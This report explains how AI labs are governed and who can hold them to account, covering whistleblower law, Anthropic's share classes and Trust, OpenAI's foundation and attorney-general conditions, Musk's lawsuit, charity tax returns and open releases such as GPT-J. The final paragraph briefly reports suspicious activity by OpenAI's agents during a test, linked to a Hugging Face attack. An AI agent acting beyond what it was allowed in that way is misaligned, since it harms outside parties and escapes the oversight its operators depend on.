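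Neither SB 53 nor the SEC's rule protects an engineer outside the safety team who wants to warn officials about a lawful but dangerous experiment. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect that engineer if Congress passed it. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers to public safety even when no one had broken the law, and stop companies from making workers sign away that protection.

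## Who can hold closed and open labs to account

A whistleblower's report changes nothing unless it reaches someone who can make the lab act. Who has that power depends mostly on the lab's legal form and share structure. Four questions are enough to work it out for almost any lab:

1. Who appoints and removes the directors?
2. Who can sue if the directors break their duties?
3. What must the lab file publicly?
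4. Can outsiders check its technical claims?

### Founder-led private labs

At most American companies, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Founders can negotiate more control when investors are desperate to back them. In 2025 The Information reported that Mira Murati's vote on the board of Thinking Machines outweighed those of all the other directors combined. The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 times the usual votes, and the team had agreed to let Murati cast them. Under those terms, nobody could remove Murati, and an investor with a board seat could only advise.

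SSI has not announced who sits on its board or how its shares vote. Outsiders can sometimes learn a little from a company's charter, which sets out the classes of shares and their votes. Delaware sells copies to anyone for companies incorporated there. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found a folder of Anthropic's old charters that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state while the company was still private. They show that Anthropic's stated public benefit changed from humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in 2021 to humanity's long-term benefit. But investors usually divide up board seats in a voting agreement separate from the charter, and a private company doesn't have to file that agreement.

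Shareholders in these labs can sue over fraud or over directors who breach their duties, while everyone else depends on officials to hold the labs to account. Outsiders can test the model Thinking Machines has released, but SSI has released nothing for them to test.

### What a public benefit corporation owes

Thinking Machines, Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are all public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires directors of such companies to weigh the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter, but it doesn't set how much weight each gets. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board could comply whether it delayed a model for six months of tests or released it the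 next day.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and facts about that progress. A company may publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but Delaware law requires neither.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance. At a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $240 million at Thinking Machines' 2025 valuation of $12 billion. At a listed company, they must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

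Listing therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic. Before, a shareholder needed 2% of the company, which was worth about $28 billion at the offer price of $83. A shareholder now needs roughly 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price. The $28 billion figure assumes about 17 billion shares in total, an estimate based on the 846.8 million in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts at about 5% of the total. Winning a suit would still be hard because the duty is so loose.

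The public, which the company is supposed to benefit, can't sue over the balance. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a model can still sue over the injury, as they could sue any company. The public also can't demand the statement. Anyone can buy a single Anthropic share and receive it as a shareholder, but the public can't buy shares in a private lab.

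A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Since 2020 Delaware has required only a majority vote for this, unless the company's charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, a benefit corporation under Nevada law, dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The public learned of this from CNBC more than a year later.

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

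Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls its governance structure "novel". It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
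| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), three of the company's seven directors are chosen by general vote and the Trust chooses the other four, one of them subject to a further approval. Investors who bought shares in November therefore choose no directors if the founders vote together. If most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

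The seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up about 10% of Anthropic. They have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. Investors have had little financial reason to resist such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

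Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a general vote. Suppliers also have influence through their contracts, which, as Zinner points out, govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used this to put pressure on the company.

The Trust is supposed to check both the founders and the investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Their pay is hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to a source of Weinberg, a reporter at The Information. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The four in office at the time of the filing were a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard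 physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Suppose the trustees believe that a new model is too dangerous to release. They can't order Anthropic to stop, because their main power is over who sits on the board. They could ask the four directors they chose to vote against the release, and replace any who refused. Those four seats are a majority, so the directors in them could then halt the release or dismiss the chief executive. This would take time, and the trustees would first have to know about the danger. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly refers release decisions to the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

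The Trust also has to fill its seats to hold a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The Trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to choose.

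Others can overrule the Trust as well. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, said that no outsiders knew the exact terms. In June, Fortune (2026) still described this power as a supermajority's right to terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule it.

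The employees are a questionable safeguard against the founders, who employ them. Most also own shares, so halting a profitable model would cost them money. They might well side with the trustees in a real emergency, but when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

In early October the Trust's governing agreement was still unpublished, and loops noted that the Trust doesn't have to make public filings. According to the lawyers quoted in the 2024 critique, the company can enforce that agreement in court, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Here too, the people the arrangement exists to protect have no right to sue.

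### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's commercial company. It owns about 26% of the company's equity and holds special Class N shares that let it choose every director. This structure dates from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, which could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not object. Both imposed conditions. Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, reports that Delaware insisted that the safety mission come before the company's financial interests.

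California's conditions are public. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, have to balance profit against its public purpose even when the subject is safety. The other important terms are these:

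- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but attends its meetings and gets the information it gets.
- At least one more director must serve only the foundation within a year.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least annually.
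- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter.
- The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to any material cut in its own rights.

The foundation also has to approve any change to the company's stated mission, so shareholders can't drop it by a simple vote.

The memorandum gives the foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors, but does not use that word for the power to remove them. Shareholders may therefore also have some power to remove directors.

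There is some evidence that OpenAI's safety committee does its job. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the reorganisation, welcomed this but found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. OpenAI had not published what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the committee is entitled to see.

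Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. Two new directors on both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that buy from OpenAI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, then joined only the foundation's board, about a month before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on both. He observes the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the conditions were stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors with two roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

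Only the attorney general and the foundation are parties to the memorandum, so a member of the public can't go to court to enforce it. The two parties can also agree to end it. A critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify any terms that kept it from getting a good price for its shares. The public would have no vote on such a change, although California would have to agree to it in writing.

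### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors to American charities usually can't sue over how the charity uses an unrestricted gift. But Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, got his case to trial by arguing that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and enriched itself unjustly. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, according to Ruwitch (2026). He also wanted the court to remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business.

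OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence.

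A deadline like this is awkward for donors to a closed lab. They need time to find out what the lab is doing, and courts may count from the day they should have noticed. Musk was also far from a typical donor. Few people who give $500 to a charity could pay for such a trial, and Musk owned a rival lab, xAI. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to slow down a competitor.

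However, the case made some information public. Kolter's account of the two delayed models came from his testimony, and OpenAI had not volunteered it.

### Labs inside listed companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised DeepMind's founders an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind's founders then negotiated for years for more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. The lab's head therefore answers to Alphabet's managers like the head of any other division.

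SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed, as Weinberg notes. Its other shareholders may find it hard to sue on the company's behalf because SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets a listed company bar such suits by anyone with less than 3% of its shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $30 billion.

Both companies publish audited accounts, but a lab's finances can be hard to pick out in them. Alphabet reports much of its spending on developing general AI models in a group-wide category with other costs. DeepMind's British company also files accounts, but much of its income has come from other parts of Alphabet, so it is hard to tell from them whether its research makes money.

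Materiality makes this worse. A failed safety test that cost a small lab $200 million could be the most important fact in its prospectus. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, the same loss is 0.05% of sales. A lab inside a very large company can therefore have a serious problem that its parent never has to disclose to investors.

### Open non-profits and their tax returns

The Allen Institute for AI has no shareholders. At non-profits like it, directors generally choose their own successors, and donors exert influence mostly by giving or withholding the next grant. State attorneys general can sue if a charity misuses its assets, and the IRS can revoke its tax exemption.

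American charities must file a return each year, normally the IRS's Form 990. It covers income, spending, grants and deals with insiders, and lists the pay of directors, senior managers and the best-paid staff. It also covers governance, such as whether the charity has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Anyone may ask a charity for its last three returns without giving a reason, and websites such as ProPublica's publish them for free. The public has no equivalent right at a public benefit corporation.

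Members of the public can read a charity's tax return, but they can't sue if they think the charity has abandoned its purpose. They can complain to the IRS or the attorney general, and either may decline to act. A charity whose year ends in December can, with an extension, file as late as the following 15 November, so the public may learn of a payment made in January nearly two years later. Most charities can also hide their donors' names on the public copy.

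The return contains accounts and a short description of the charity's work, but no test results. The OpenAI Foundation's return also leaves out the accounts of the commercial company, where nearly all the research happens. Even so, journalists spotted a change in OpenAI's stated mission from its returns. The 2023 return gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return, which became public in late 2025, dropped both the word "safely" and the part about money. The new wording changed nobody's duties, because the legal mission is the one in the foundation's charter.

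The Allen Institute does best on the last of the four questions, because outsiders can repeat its work.

| Form | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can sue over directors' duties | Public filings | Can outsiders check the technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder-led private company (SSI, Thinking Machines) | Usually shareholders, but founders may hold most of the votes | Shareholders | Charter; a Form D for most share sales | SSI: no. Thinking Machines: partly |
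| Public benefit corporation with a trust (Anthropic) | Founders control three seats, the Trust four | Shareholders; for the balancing duty, only those with $2 million in shares | Prospectus, annual and quarterly reports | Released models only |
| Company controlled by a charity (OpenAI) | The foundation appoints all and can remove them | Shareholders; attorneys general, over the charity and its conditions | Charity's tax return; annual mission report | Released models only |
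| Lab inside a listed company (Google DeepMind, SpaceX) | Shareholders, with founders holding most or many of the votes | Shareholders, sometimes only large ones | The parent's reports, with the lab mixed in | Released models and published papers |
| Open non-profit (Allen Institute for AI) | Usually the board itself | Attorney general | Tax return | Yes, almost completely |

### Does openness make a lab accountable?

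Publishing its work does not by itself make a lab accountable, though people who campaign for open AI often assume it does. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and did not become a non-profit until 2023. In its early years it published almost everything it made, but it had no directors who could be removed and no public tax return.

EleutherAI released the Pile, a large text dataset for training language models, at the end of 2020, and half a year later it released the weights of GPT-J, a model trained on the Pile. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner went through the files of one part of the dataset, called Books3, and identified more than 170,000 titles, which showed that it consisted of pirated books. No outsider could have examined GPT-4's training data this way, because OpenAI has not released it.

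But Reisner could only report what had already happened. A Danish anti-piracy group got Books3 taken off the main site that hosted it, but other copies stayed online. The weights of EleutherAI's GPT-J were just as hard to recall. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool for writing scam emails whose seller reportedly based it on GPT-J. EleutherAI could not close a criminal's account, as OpenAI can, because using GPT-J did not require one. Even an excellent board could not have withdrawn the model after thousands of people had copied it.

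Openness can also expose a company to lawsuits that a secretive one avoids. Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model, in February 2023, named Books3 as training data, and authors relied on this when they sued the company that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, did not name its datasets. The omission may have had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but other labs' lawyers have probably noticed that Meta's disclosure gave the authors evidence.

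In 2023 OpenAI had the opposite combination. It kept GPT-4's design secret, but a charity's board had complete formal control of the company, including the right to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public no examples.

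Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, gave some of their reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and that worries about product safety had not caused it. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check Toner's account against the documents.

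If Toner is right, the board's legal powers did not help much because the directors depended on Altman for information. A director's right to see records is little use if the director doesn't know what to ask for. The power to dismiss Altman was also limited in practice. Staff and investors revolted, Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the staff's letter calling for Altman's return. He now runs SSI, and the public can't tell whether it has an independent board.

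The 2025 conditions make another such revolt less likely to succeed, because the attorneys general would be watching and the safety committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone. They do less to keep directors informed. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's board receives about safety, but that doesn't help if managers don't inform the board either. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a test on 27 June 2026, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, and advised that stopping the test "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee.
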